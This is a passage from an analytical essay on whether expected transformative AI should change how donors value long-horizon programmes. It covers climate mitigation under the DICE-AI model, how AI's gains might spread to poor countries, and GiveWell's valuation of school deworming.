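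Even people who accept MacAskill's case have few tested projects to fund. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) acknowledges that the case depends on how convincing the concrete actions are, and presents its own list as possibilities that nobody has vetted deeply. Vaintrob and West also struggled to find animal projects they could recommend. Until better projects appear, doubt about whether a project will help or harm is a reason to prefer institutions that can correct their own mistakes. An appeals court can reverse a bad ruling on farm animals, but an AI enforcing a permanent ban would keep enforcing it even after everyone had seen the harm.

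## Climate mitigation

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions, or mitigation, is the usual test of whether AI undercuts long-horizon work, because few other investments pay off over such a long time. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) uses a standard climate model in which about 22% of each tonne of carbon dioxide stays in the air more or less permanently and another 22% takes centuries to leave. Avoiding a tonne of emissions in 2027 therefore prevents some harm in 2050, some in 2100 and some long after.

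Climate damage also tends to grow with the economy, so a funder should discount it at a low rate, as with other proportional harms. With Ye and colleagues' preferred values (δ = 1.1% and η = 1.35) and growth of 2%, the effective rate is 1.8% a year, less than half the 4% in the earlier examples. The lower rate puts more of the value in later years, when transformative AI may already have arrived. With a 10% hazard and k = 0, a permanent stream of prevented harm loses 85% of its value, compared with 71% at the 4% rate. Even at the survey panel's hazard of 2.1% a year, it loses 54%.

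These losses are calculated as if an extra tonne of emissions does no harm after the transition. People who want to relax climate efforts think this is roughly right, and their critics think a tonne could do more harm than before.

### The bet on AI

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the best-known case for worrying less about climate targets at an AI summit in Washington in 2024. Asked whether the world could meet AI's energy needs without missing its conservation targets, he replied that it would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it". He added, as TechSpot reported, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, expressed a similar view in September 2026. According to Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026), Huang expects the world to burn much more fossil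 fuel in four or five years, but thinks it has never been better prepared to move to sustainable energy.

Schmidt was defending data centres, and the bet is easier to accept for them than for climate work in general. According to the International Energy Agency's *AI and climate change*, data centres cause about 0.5% of the world's emissions from burning fuel, a share the agency expects to reach 1% to 1.4% by 2030. A government could let companies build them freely and still spend as much as before on cutting other emissions.

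Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, replied that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies and that most of AI's benefits were still promises. He also thought that chatbots, which use most of the power, were the wrong kind of AI for addressing climate change. The second objection is weaker now that general-purpose models solve open problems in mathematics, although those results do not themselves reduce emissions.

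AI could weaken the case for cutting emissions by making clean energy cheap, removing carbon dioxide from the air, helping people adapt to a hotter world, or making them rich enough to bear the losses.

Of the ways AI might help limit climate change, cheap clean energy gets the most attention. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has wondered whether AI might deliver the "perfect battery", and the investor Reid Hoffman thinks it could help people build fusion power. But cheap fusion in 2040 would do little about the carbon dioxide that a coal plant emitted in 2027. It would mainly reduce the value of programmes that cut emissions late, such as a law that bans petrol cars from 2040, because most drivers would have switched by then anyway. Funders therefore need to consider both when a programme avoids emissions and when those emissions would have done harm.

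Carbon removal, one of Amodei's hopes, could also cancel past emissions. Ye and colleagues estimate that a tonne emitted in 2025 does $84 of harm if there is no AI boom and climate policy stays weak. If the harm is spread evenly over time at the 1.8% rate, about $20 of it falls before 2040. If AI makes it possible to remove the tonne in 2040 for $10, equivalent to about $5 in 2025, avoiding the emission in 2025 would still be worth about $25, or 30% of the original $84. If removal cost $50, avoiding the emission would be worth about $47.

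Those figures assume that somebody pays for the removal. Jacobin points out that removal is a public good that makes nobody any money, although the UN climate panel's models already project that it will grow a thousandfold in two or three decades. If the world is too badly organised to cut emissions, as Schmidt assumes, it may also be too badly organised to pay for cleaning them up. Cheap clean energy needs less organising, since people would buy it to save money.

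Before the AI boom, the economist William Nordhaus was already known for models in which heavy spending to prevent distant climate damage wasn't worthwhile, partly because future people would be rich enough to afford the damage. Faster growth strengthens that argument, but it also raises emissions and gives people more to lose. Ye and colleagues added AI to DICE, Nordhaus's best-known model, to find out which effect is larger.

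### A climate model with AI in it

In DICE, an imaginary planner for the whole world chooses, in five-year steps, how much output to consume, invest and spend on cutting emissions. In DICE-AI, a version Ye and colleagues published in August 2026, the planner also chooses how much to invest in AI. The AI sector starts in 2020 with $0.95 trillion of equipment and other capital, and emits 220 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

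More AI raises productivity and automates work, so the economy grows faster and emits more. AI equipment also emits more per dollar than other equipment. But uses of AI such as better-run electricity grids reduce emissions by up to 10%, with a reduction of about 3 billion tonnes in 2035. By helping people adapt, for example through better flood warnings, AI also removes up to 42% of climate damage at any given temperature. Without that help, damage as a share of output is 0.35% times the square of the warming in degrees Celsius, or 3.1% at 3°C.

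Without an AI boom, annual growth in output per person falls to 1.8% by 2100. In the modest scenario, AI has effects like those of earlier information technology, and growth settles at about 2.1%. In the fast scenario, which is based on past industrial revolutions, growth rises to 4.1% by 2100.

Under weak climate policy (an average carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020, rising 2.5% a year), the world warms by 3.4°C by 2100 without an AI boom. Modest AI adds 0.1°C and fast AI adds 0.8°C. Yearly emissions in 2100 are 61.8 billion tonnes without an AI boom, 76.2 billion with modest AI and 111.1 billion with fast AI.

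In the fast scenario, extra economic activity adds 21.2 billion tonnes of emissions in 2100 and the AI sector's own equipment adds 40.4 billion, while uses of AI that cut emissions save only about 12 billion. The equipment alone would emit more than the roughly 35 billion tonnes that, by the IEA's estimate, the world emitted by burning fuel in 2024. The equipment figure depends on the assumption that the AI sector's emissions per dollar of equipment fall no faster than the rest of the economy's after 2050. If AI companies ran on solar or nuclear power, most of the increase could disappear.

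People are still much better off with AI. In the fast scenario, its benefits are worth as much as a permanent 87% rise in consumption, and the extra warming cancels 23 percentage points of that, or about a quarter. In the modest scenario, the extra warming cancels about a fifth of a much smaller gain. The best possible worldwide carbon price would cut the loss from 23 points to one in the fast scenario but save only 1.3 points in the modest one, so good climate policy is worth far more over the whole century if AI is fast. It also makes AI a better investment, because a less damaged economy gets more out of it. Limiting warming to 2°C raises the share of output that the planner should put into fast AI in 2100 from 5.1% to 12.7%.

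### The cost of one more tonne

A donor who pays to avoid a tonne of emissions today needs to know the social cost of carbon. The table gives Ye and colleagues' estimates in 2019 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Climate policy | AI | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | Warming this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No boom | $84 | $97 | $166 | $492 | 3.4°C |
| Weak | Modest | $61 | $72 | $126 | $376 | 3.5°C |
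| Weak | Fast | $105 | $138 | $396 | $4,239 | 4.2°C |
| Best carbon price | No boom | $69 | $79 | $132 | $356 | 2.6°C |
| Best carbon price | Modest | $53 | $61 | $105 | $291 | 2.8°C |
| Best carbon price | Fast | $36 | $46 | $105 | $557 | 3.3°C |
| 2°C limit | No boom | $105 | $122 | $222 | $524 | 2.0°C |
| 2°C limit | Modest | $98 | $117 | $226 | $521 | 2.0°C |
| 2°C limit | Fast | $171 | $227 | $677 | $481 | 2.0°C |

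(For fast AI with weak policy, the paper's main text gives $425 in 2050 and $4,107 in 2100, but its detailed results list those figures under a run without AI-aided adaptation.)

Under weak policy, modest AI lowers the cost of each tonne of emissions because its help with adaptation outweighs the extra emissions. Fast AI raises that cost by a quarter in 2025 and to more than eight times the original figure in 2100, because by then each tonne affects a much larger economy in a climate that is already very hot.

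Under the optimal carbon price, fast AI roughly halves the social cost of carbon in 2025, to $36 instead of $69, but raises it by 2100, to $557 instead of $356. With η above 1, faster growth reduces the weight of later damage even though the damage grows with the economy. Investing in AI also earns more than cutting emissions. The planner therefore cuts emissions less in the early decades and more from about 2060, and emissions reach net zero by 2100. Yearly spending on cuts in 2100 is about $95 trillion, compared with $11 trillion without an AI boom.

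A climate fund that could avoid a tonne of emissions for $50 in 2025 should have done so in eight of the table's nine cases. The exception combines fast AI with the best carbon price. The case for relaxing mitigation therefore depends on both fast AI and governments worldwide following an excellent climate policy for the rest of the century.

Real policy is somewhere between weak and excellent. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN report estimating that warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100. That is closer to the model's 2.6°C under the best carbon price than to its 3.4°C under weak policy. So a fund cannot be sure whether fast AI makes avoiding a tonne of emissions today more or less valuable. Leaving aside the 2°C limit, the values in the table range from about half to one and a quarter times the original.

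The estimate of climate damage matters much more. With fast AI and the best carbon price, the 2025 cost is $36. It rises to $313 if warming slows economic growth itself, by about 0.6 percentage points a year at 3°C, and falls to $19 with a milder estimate of damage.

### How far the result reaches

Many people who expect transformative AI expect the economy to grow much faster than 4.1% a year, and the forecasts and scenarios described earlier ranged from 7.4% to 30%. To keep total emissions from rising, emissions per dollar of output would have to fall by 4% a year at 4.1% growth, 13% at 15% growth, and 23% at 30% growth. Emissions per dollar fell by about 1.8% a year between 2015 and 2021.

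Explosive growth could make the climate much worse than DICE-AI suggests, but an economy that doubles every five years could also replace its power stations very quickly. The model can't show which effect would be larger, because Ye and colleagues assume that the helpful uses of AI never cut emissions by more than a tenth and that AI does not make other ways of cutting emissions cheaper. Those assumptions rule out the breakthrough that Schmidt is betting on. The result is a good warning about AI that speeds up growth without transforming energy, but weak evidence against Schmidt's bet.

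Ye and colleagues also calculated that, to cancel all of AI's extra emissions, its helpful uses would have to cut the world's emissions per dollar of output by about 28% in the modest scenario and 90% in the fast one. In 2050 terms, the 90% cut is like going from Pakistan's level to Sweden's, and Sweden took 26 years to make a comparable reduction. Ye and colleagues call this probably unrealistic. It does seem out of reach through better-run grids, but much less so with an energy source that is cheaper than coal everywhere.

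The link between growth and emissions may also be weaker than in the model. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 update, estimates that AI-driven growth would raise world energy demand by only 1% to 4% in 2035, because most of the growth would be in office work in rich countries, which uses relatively little energy. It also finds that energy policy and technology matter much more. But the IEA added up productivity gains task by task and looked only nine years ahead, so its estimate is a better check on the modest scenario than on the fast one.

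### How much AI could cut by 2035

Estimates of how much AI could directly cut emissions vary widely, even over the next decade. The IEA estimated in 2025 that existing uses of AI could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 if they spread widely, three to four times what data centres would emit. This cut is about 5% of energy-related emissions, and Axios's *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the agency as calling it "far smaller than what is needed". *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) puts the savings at 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, compared with 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes emitted by data centres.

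Stern and colleagues estimated how much AI could cut emissions from electricity, meat and dairy, and cars. They rated how affordable, attractive and accessible each low-carbon product would be with and without AI, then used the adoption curves of earlier technologies to turn the ratings into market shares. They estimated that better management of solar and wind power would cut emissions by 1.8 billion tonnes, changes to cars by 0.5 to 0.6 billion, and replacing meat and dairy with alternatives by 0.9 to 3 billion. Food therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference between their low and high estimates.

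In the high estimate, these alternatives take 27% to 50% of the market by 2035, compared with 8% to 14% without AI. That looks very optimistic, given Clatterbuck's doubts about whether people would switch even if they could afford to. Without food, the estimate falls to about 2.3 billion tonnes, which is still more than the IEA's figure, though the two studies count different things.

Both are estimates of what AI could do if governments and companies used it well. The IEA warned that there was "no momentum" to ensure they would, and its 2026 survey of energy companies found that a lack of digital skills was the biggest barrier. Self-driving cars could also draw people away from buses and trains, which would cancel some of the savings. Stern and colleagues left out such rebound effects and any extra emissions from faster growth. Neither study includes major breakthroughs in energy, so their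 figures are a poor guide to what transformative AI could do later.

### Damage that comes too early for AI

In DICE, climate damage in a given year depends only on that year's temperature, so if AI cooled the planet in 2060, the damage would shrink at once. In reality, a melted ice sheet would not grow back for a very long time, and extinct species would stay extinct. DICE's allowance for such tipping points, equal to 1% of output at 3°C, also disappears when the temperature falls. Calculations of this kind therefore overstate the benefit of cooling the planet late.

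A short delay adds fairly little warming, however. The UN climate panel's central estimate is 0.45°C of warming for every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a decade of burning fossil fuels at the 2024 rate adds about 0.16°C. If a funder gives up work that would have cut those emissions by a tenth, the extra warming is less than 0.02°C. Most tipping points also take decades or longer to unfold, which might give a powerful AI time to respond. Delay is still risky because nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are, and a coal plant built in the meantime may run for 40 years.

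Hattiangadi and colleagues argue against waiting for AGI because they think there is no basis for expecting it soon. That is hard to reconcile with AI's recent record, but the case against waiting doesn't depend on it. They also say that emissions must fall by 18% before the end of the decade for the world to have a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe. Even if AGI arrives in 2028, it would have very little time to rebuild the energy system before that deadline.

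Cutting emissions also insures against the possibility that AI won't make carbon removal cheap. Suppose a fund values avoiding a tonne of emissions at $25 if AI makes removal cheap by 2040 and somebody pays for it, and at $84 otherwise. If avoiding a tonne costs $50, the fund should go ahead unless it thinks the first scenario has more than about a 58% chance. The fund can therefore expect AI to succeed at other tasks and still invest, as long as it thinks AI may well fail at this one.

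Uncertainty about warming strengthens the case for mitigation, because damage rises faster than temperature. If the world is equally likely to warm by 2°C or 4°C, the average damage in the DICE climate-economy model is 3.5% of output, compared with 3.1% if 3°C is certain. Ye and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about damage, discounting and the course of AI can justify stricter policy than the standard model recommends, even if AI makes adaptation much easier.

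### Whether promises weaken present effort

If the promise of a future technology leads people to do less now, it does harm even before anyone knows whether the technology will work. Jacobin describes Huang's vague optimism as part of a change in the language of climate obstruction, and compares it with Nordhaus's 2013 assumption of a "backstop technology" that could replace all fossil fuels. This argument is about rhetoric and does not show that anyone cut their efforts as a result.

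Experiments on other technologies have given mixed results. In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (2017), Campbell-Arvai and colleagues told American adults about ways of removing carbon from the air. Reading about some of them made climate change seem less threatening, which reduced support for cutting emissions. But Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz found the opposite in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016). Germans who learned about cooling the planet with reflective particles spent more of their own money on offsetting emissions, perhaps because such a drastic idea made the problem seem more serious.

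Neither experiment tested promises about AI, which are vaguer and come from richer and more powerful people. The experiments also didn't test politicians or investors, whose decisions matter more than the average voter's. A promise that AI will handle the problem probably resembles the reassuring news about carbon removal more than the alarming news about reflective particles, so it seems likely to reduce mitigation efforts, but nobody has measured by how much.

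The DICE-AI results show how such a loss could do serious harm. The model's planner can safely do less at first only because it will spend $95 trillion a year by 2100. Real governments can also do less at first, but their successors may refuse to spend that much later. The world would then end up closer to the fast scenario with weak policy, in which avoiding a tonne of emissions in 2025 was worth $105 instead of $36.

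### Emission cuts or resilience

Some people who take short timelines seriously want to change the kind of climate work they fund. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global disasters, would focus on catastrophes that could happen in the next couple of decades, such as extreme weather that ruins harvests on several continents in the same year. Cutting emissions now would barely change the temperature by then, so he gives more weight to adaptation and resilience.

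Johannes Ackva, who has directed climate grants at the charity Founders Pledge, agreed that short AI timelines favour quicker projects but thought the effect was small. Ackva considered sudden climate collapse unlikely and said nobody knew whether rapid AGI would bring clean technology or more emissions. Ackva thought donors who expect AGI soon should fund work on AI risk instead of rearranging their climate grants.

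Ackva's example was a 10% chance of AGI by 2032, which reduces later benefits only slightly. Metaculus users now put the chance at 75% by October 2036, so the reduction is no longer small if AI wipes out all later benefits. With a 10% hazard, ρ = 4% and k = 0, a resilience project that helps people for the next ten years loses 35% of its value, while the emission cut loses 85%. This makes the resilience project about 4.3 times as attractive relative to the emission cut as it was before. If k is 0.5 for both, the factor is only 1.4.

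Denkenberger's shift is therefore large only for someone who thinks AI will make old emissions harmless, and the DICE-AI results give little support for that view. In the fast scenario with weak policy, AI-aided adaptation reduces the loss from AI's extra warming only from 26% of consumption to 23%, while the best carbon price reduces it to 2.5% without AI-aided adaptation. The adaptation figure also depends on an untested assumption that AI could eventually prevent at most half of the damage in areas such as farming and health, and none in others such as forestry and tourism.

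A donor torn between short-term and long-term investments could look for emission cuts that also bring early benefits. Methane warms the planet strongly but stays in the air for only about a decade, so repairing a leaking gas pipeline in 2027 does much of its good before 2040. Satellites and AI already help companies find such leaks sooner.

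## Whether the gains from AI would reach the world's poor

Many of the programmes that donors compare are in poor countries, while most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China. If AI makes Californians richer in 2032 but leaves a family in Malawi as poor as before, a bednet or a cash grant in Malawi will do as much good in 2035 as it would have without AI. If AI makes the family poorer, because jobs that Malawi would have attracted never come, extra money will be worth more to them than donors now assume.

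### Routes to poor households

Lower prices are the gain from AI that could reach the poor with the least outside help. If AI lowers the cost of making clothes or fertiliser, everyone who buys them benefits. But the poorest families spend most of their money on food. A family that spends 5% of its budget on clothes saves only 2.5% of its budget if the price of clothes halves. Cheaper grain would help a family in town much more, but it would hurt farmers who sell grain, and many of the world's poorest people are farmers. A country also has to export something to pay for its imports, so cheap foreign goods help it less if its own exports lose value.

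AI services can spread faster, because many require only a phone. According to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. But that group includes China, India and Brazil, and the poorest countries are far behind. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had taken up ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. The gap between whole populations is wider, because a smaller share of people in poor countries are online.

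Where these services arrive, they may help people without making them rich. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts saved some farmers up to $560 each. In Kenya, an AI adviser on WhatsApp helped only the small businesses that were already doing well. Mobile money had similar limits. According to Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), the phone payment service M-Pesa reduced poverty and helped East African families through bad times, but the evidence that it raised productivity across the economy is much weaker. Good farming advice by phone might replace a charity that sends out advisers, but people would still need bednets.

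Migration would let people move to where the gains are. A worker who leaves a poor country for a rich one can often earn several times as much in the same job, and ageing countries may want more carers even if AI does most office work. But voters who lose their jobs to AI may not welcome foreign workers, and robots could eventually do care work too.

AI also creates demand for some exports. Developing countries supply about half of global exports of products used to build AI systems, but the five largest suppliers among them are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand, none of which is among the poorest. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which is among the poorest, dominates the world's supply of cobalt. Rethink Priorities warns that a boom in such minerals could enrich rulers who have little need for productive citizens and therefore little reason to govern well, a pattern economists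 call the resource curse.

### How long HIV treatment took to reach Africa

New medicines are the gain donors most often expect from AI, and HIV treatment shows how late such a gain can reach the poor. In 1996 doctors showed that a combination of three drugs could keep people with HIV alive for years. The American death rate from HIV fell by 47% between 1996 and 1997. But the drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient per year, and most people with HIV lived in Africa.

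In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350 a year. Yet at the end of 2003, according to the World Health Organization, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were on treatment, or 2% of those who needed it. Coverage rose to 17% in 2005, 44% in 2008 and 49% in 2010, though by then the organization was using a broader definition of need. It took 14 years for the drugs to reach about half of those who needed them.

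Even after a price cut of about 97%, most patients and health ministries couldn't afford treatment at $350. Treatment spread after rich countries agreed to pay, through the Global Fund, set up in 2002, and PEPFAR, an American programme that President Bush announced in 2003. African governments also had to cooperate. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and researchers at Harvard later estimated that his government's delays caused more than 330,000 deaths.

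Earlier technologies took even longer to spread. The World Bank estimates that lower-income countries got the steam engine about 80 years late, electricity 40 years late and the internet 20 years late. The table uses each delay as the time between the arrival of transformative AI and the arrival of its gains in a poor country. As before, h = 10% and ρ = 4%, and a programme's benefits stop once the gains arrive (k = 0).

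| Precedent | Delay in years | Value kept by a permanent benefit | Value kept by the school | School's value relative to the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV drugs | 14 | 59% | 15% | 0.4 times |
| Internet | 20 | 68% | 26% | 0.8 times |
| Electricity | 40 | 86% | 79% | 2.4 times |
| Steam engine | 80 | 97% | 100% | 3 times |

The school does more good than the medicine if the delay is longer than about 22 years. A permanent benefit that starts at once, such as clean water, keeps more than half its value even with the shortest delay in the table.

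These delays halved from steam to electricity and halved again for the internet, which suggests that AI's will be short. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But a technology can arrive in a country long before most people there use it much. Schellekens (2025), presenting *The Next Great Divergence*, cited work by the economists Comin and Mestieri, who found that new technologies have been reaching poor countries sooner, while the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively people use them has widened.

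HIV is a better guide to how new medicines would spread than to how incomes would change. It may be an optimistic guide, because donors spent unusually large sums on HIV, partly because it also affected rich countries. Neglected tropical diseases make up roughly 12% of the world's disease burden but attract less than 1% of research spending, according to Rethink Priorities. AI drug discovery will probably also favour diseases that are profitable to treat, unless somebody pays for work on the others.

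### The export jobs that may never come

In its 2026 request for proposals, Coefficient Giving described four ways AI might change global health and development. The first two concern medicine. In one, AI brings a compressed century like the one Amodei predicts, and in the other, it speeds up research but slow trials hold back progress. In the third, AI causes explosive growth and ending poverty becomes "technically possible", but the poor have no guarantee of a share. In the fourth, AI removes one of the ways countries have escaped poverty. Factories move back to rich countries, foreign investment falls, and AI does the remote work that poor countries might have sold. Mousa added that young populations in South Asia and Africa could then become a burden instead of an advantage, because governments would collect less tax from workers to pay for health and welfare.

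Rethink Priorities examined three explanations for why poor countries stay poor. AI looks most helpful if the main obstacles are geographical, such as tropical disease, heat and poor soil. If the obstacle is bad government, AI could help or harm, since governments can use the same tools to catch tax cheats or dissidents. If the obstacle is a lack of export industries, AI looks mostly harmful. Manufacturing has helped even badly governed countries grow, and factory productivity in developing countries has tended to catch up with the world's best whatever the quality of their institutions, which is not true of most services or farming. Rethink Priorities concluded that AI may be best at removing the obstacles that matter least for long-run growth.

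The route from farm to factory work was already narrowing before modern AI, as workers in many countries moved into informal services instead. AI is now taking over some of the call-centre and basic programming work that had looked like an alternative. After generative AI arrived, employers in India advertised fewer of the white-collar jobs most open to automation, and the drop was largest for entry-level workers.

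The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones, and could make another 16.2% of jobs in the poorer group more productive. These figures could understate the risk to poorer countries because they cover only existing jobs. A country without call centres, for example, could lose the chance to create call-centre jobs.

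Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, used a simple model to show how a country can become poorer while the world becomes richer. The country has only unskilled labour, and it exports what its workers make to pay for everything else. World output is

Y = K^α · L^(1−α),

where K is the world's capital, including people's skills, L is its unskilled labour, and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Each worker earns (1 − α)Y/L. Labour-saving AI raises α, so output grows but workers get a smaller share of it. Their wage falls if

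K/L < e^(1/(1−α)).

If K/L is 2 in the model's units and AI raises α from 0.4 to 0.5, world output rises by 7%, but the wage and the country's whole income both fall by 11%. If K/L were 8, the wage would rise by about 3%, because the extra output would more than make up for labor's smaller share.

The loss may not be permanent. Higher returns encourage people to invest, and more capital makes workers more productive. In the first example, once K/L has grown by about 80% and the return on capital is back where it started, the wage is 20% higher than before AI. But land or minerals could become the scarce input, and their owners could take the gains. Interest rates could also stay high, which would hold back investment. Even if wages recover, programmes that pay off in the next two decades may do much of their good before then.

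Losing the export route would make some programmes more valuable to a donor. Suppose incomes would grow by 5% a year with exports but only 2% without them. After 23 years without exports, people would have about half the income they would otherwise have had, so with η = 1 an extra $100 would be worth 1.9 times as much to them. The persistence share k would therefore be about 1.9 for a programme that pays a fixed sum, but a programme that prepares people for export jobs could lose most of its value.

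Employment in developing countries has so far shown little sign of a general collapse. It has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI, and the launch of ChatGPT displaced fewer jobs there than in rich countries. But today's AI is a poor test of transformative AI's effects, because it can't yet run a clothing factory without workers.

### Estimates of who gains

Economists at the International Monetary Fund expect AI to make every group of countries richer, but the poorest group least. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimated each country's productivity gain based on the kinds of jobs its people do, its readiness to use AI, and its access to chips and data. They estimated that AI would raise world output by 1.3% to 4% over a decade, and American output by 1.9% to 5.6%. Advanced economies would gain up to twice as much as low-income countries, and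 the United States would gain more than three times as much as poorer countries if those countries had only limited access to AI. Better preparation would narrow the gap but not close it.

A gain of, say, 2% for a low-income country would barely affect the case for helping its people, because with η = 1 an extra dollar would keep about 98% of its value. But Cerutti and colleagues modelled modest improvements in productivity, far short of transformative AI.

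Benzell and Ye (2024), in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, modelled a much larger change. They divided the world into 17 regions and assumed that, over the next 30 years, automation reduces labour's share of American income ten times as fast as it otherwise would. The new production methods need more capital and fewer workers, so companies adopt them where wages are high and capital is cheap. In the model, American companies switch immediately, but Chinese companies don't switch until 2046.

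In Benzell and Ye's simulation, automation makes American output more than 70% higher by 2050 than it would otherwise have been, while world output is almost unchanged. If the United States would otherwise have produced a fifth of the world's output, the rest of the world would produce about 18% less in total. Investors move their money to the countries that are automating, which raises interest rates and leaves other countries short of capital. Automation increases world output substantially only after mid-century. When Benzell and Ye simulated even more extreme automation, governments in Mexico and sub-Saharan Africa could not afford their planned welfare payments in the early years.

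The simulation is a good warning about investment, but it probably makes the outlook for poor countries too bleak. Chinese companies are already among the leaders in AI, which is hard to reconcile with the simulated switch in 2046. Benzell and Ye also left out longer lives, and they treated AI as a technology that companies must invest heavily to adopt, whereas a farmer can get advice from an AI model over an ordinary phone. If AI designs cheap power stations and robots build them, capital might not stay scarce for long.

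### A tiny share of a much larger economy

The best argument that the world's poor would catch up quickly is that ending extreme poverty would cost a tiny share of a very rich world's output. About 800 million people live below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. Giving each of them the full $3 would cost about $880 billion a year, or 0.44% of a world output of roughly $200 trillion (both figures are adjusted for lower prices in poor countries). If AI made the world economy ten times larger, which would take about 16 years at 15% annual growth, the cost would fall to 0.04% of output.

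Rich countries wouldn't have to give a larger share of their income. They gave about $212 billion in aid in 2024, or 0.33% of their national income. If their economies were ten times larger and they still gave 0.33%, aid would come to about $2.1 trillion a year, more than enough for the payments. AI could also help deliver the money, and a rich enough donor could pay everyone in a poor district instead of working out who qualifies.

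But somebody would have to decide to pay. The world could end extreme poverty now for less than half a percent of its output, so a shortage of money is not the main obstacle. Aid was already about a third of one percent of donors' income in 1970, when those countries were much poorer, which suggests that wealth alone doesn't make governments more generous. The share can also fall, as the American cuts of 2025 showed. Most of today's aid doesn't go to the poorest people as cash.

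The choice might fall to a few people who own most of the AI. That would be dangerous in other ways, but only one of them would have to be generous. If the world economy grew tenfold, an owner who received 1% of the world's income could pay the whole bill with less than 5% of their own. If ten such owners each had an independent 10% chance of being willing, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would pay. Their choices would probably not be independent, though, since they would face similar pressures from rivals and governments. The governments of poor countries would also have to let the money reach the poor, and some might keep it.

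Poor countries could try to tax the gains instead of relying on donations. Benzell and Ye simulated a basic income of $5,000 a year for Americans. When a tax on corporate profits pays for it, companies leave the country and every group ends up worse off, but when a consumption tax pays for it, low-skilled workers end up better off. If the United States can't tax AI companies' profits on its own, Malawi has even less chance, and Malawians consume too little for a consumption tax to raise much. Korinek and Stiglitz proposed a global minimum tax on capital and international rules that would help countries tax digital sales within their borders. They also pointed out that no system exists for moving money from the countries that gain to those that lose, and that governments care mostly about their own citizens.

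A donor needs a rough probability that the gains will arrive, but doesn't have to predict who will pay for them. With a ten-year delay and the assumptions from the HIV comparison, and ignoring extinction, the donor should choose the medicine over the school only if that probability is above about 74%.

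## Income gains from child health, nutrition and schooling

Much of what donors spend on poor children is meant to raise the children's earnings decades later. The best long-run evidence comes from school deworming programmes, which give every pupil pills that kill intestinal worms. The worms stunt children's growth and cause weakness and anaemia. Treatment costs less than $1 a year per child. Nearly all of the estimated benefit is extra adult income, so deworming should be among the first programmes to lose value if AI undercuts investments that take decades to pay off.

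### Twenty years of following Kenyan pupils

A charity dewormed children at 75 primary schools in Busia, a farming district in western Kenya where more than 90% of pupils had worms. It could not afford to start everywhere at once, so a third of the schools began in 1998, a third in 1999 and the rest in 2001. Pupils in the first two groups were therefore due 2.4 more years of treatment on average than those in the last. *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) followed a sample of about 7,500 pupils into adulthood, wherever they had moved, and surveyed 84% of those still alive after 20 years.

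Fifteen to 20 years after treatment, people from the early schools lived in households that consumed $305 (14%) more per person each year, adjusted for Kenyan prices. Their own earnings were $80 (6.5%) a year higher. Neither result is conclusive, because if the pills did nothing, a gap as large as the one in consumption would still appear about 6% of the time, and one as large as the gap in earnings about 30% of the time.

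The gains also varied widely between groups. Consumption rose by $513 for men and $89 for women. It rose by $886 for people who were over 12 when the programme began, while younger pupils seem to have gained nothing. Floods had probably made worm infections unusually bad that year, so the same pills might do less elsewhere.

Hamory and colleagues estimated a return of 37% a year, even without counting gains after year 25, because the pills are so cheap. A funder who wants a 10% return could therefore accept an almost 20% chance each year that AI wipes out all later benefits, which puts the median date for that event three years away. However, the funders who know the trial's results best do not take them at face value, as this calculation does.

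### How GiveWell values a treated child

GiveWell had directed more than $163 million to deworming charities by the end of 2022. *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* (Cohen) describes its method. GiveWell's researchers pool the Kenyan surveys and find an income gain of about 11%. Based on the pills' effects on children's health, they would have expected about 1%. Because the evidence comes from one noisy trial, they keep only 13% of the measured effect and assume a gain of 1.4%, starting eight years after treatment and lasting 40 years.

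The surveys suggest that the gain may fade. Treated people earned roughly 26% more than the others after ten years, 7% more after 15 and 4% more after 20. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* calculated that a gain shrinking by 12% a year would be worth 60% less over 40 years than GiveWell had assumed. Cohen replied that the surveys measured income in different ways and that many people were still at school during the first one. Of ten other long-run studies of childhood, three suggested that the effects faded, two suggested that they grew, and five were mixed. GiveWell gave fading half the weight and reduced its estimate by 10%.

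To compare income with health, GiveWell (2025) assigns one point to doubling a person's consumption for a year and 134 points to saving a five-year-old's life. It values income on a logarithmic scale, so a 1.4% rise is worth about 0.02 points a year. Over 40 years, with a 4% discount rate and the reduction for fading, this comes to about 0.27 points per treated child. Deworming nearly 500 children as badly infected as those in Busia therefore does about as much good as saving one life. With a 10% hazard and no benefit after the transition (k = 0), about 3,000 children would have to be treated to do the same good.

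### The argument over the 4% rate

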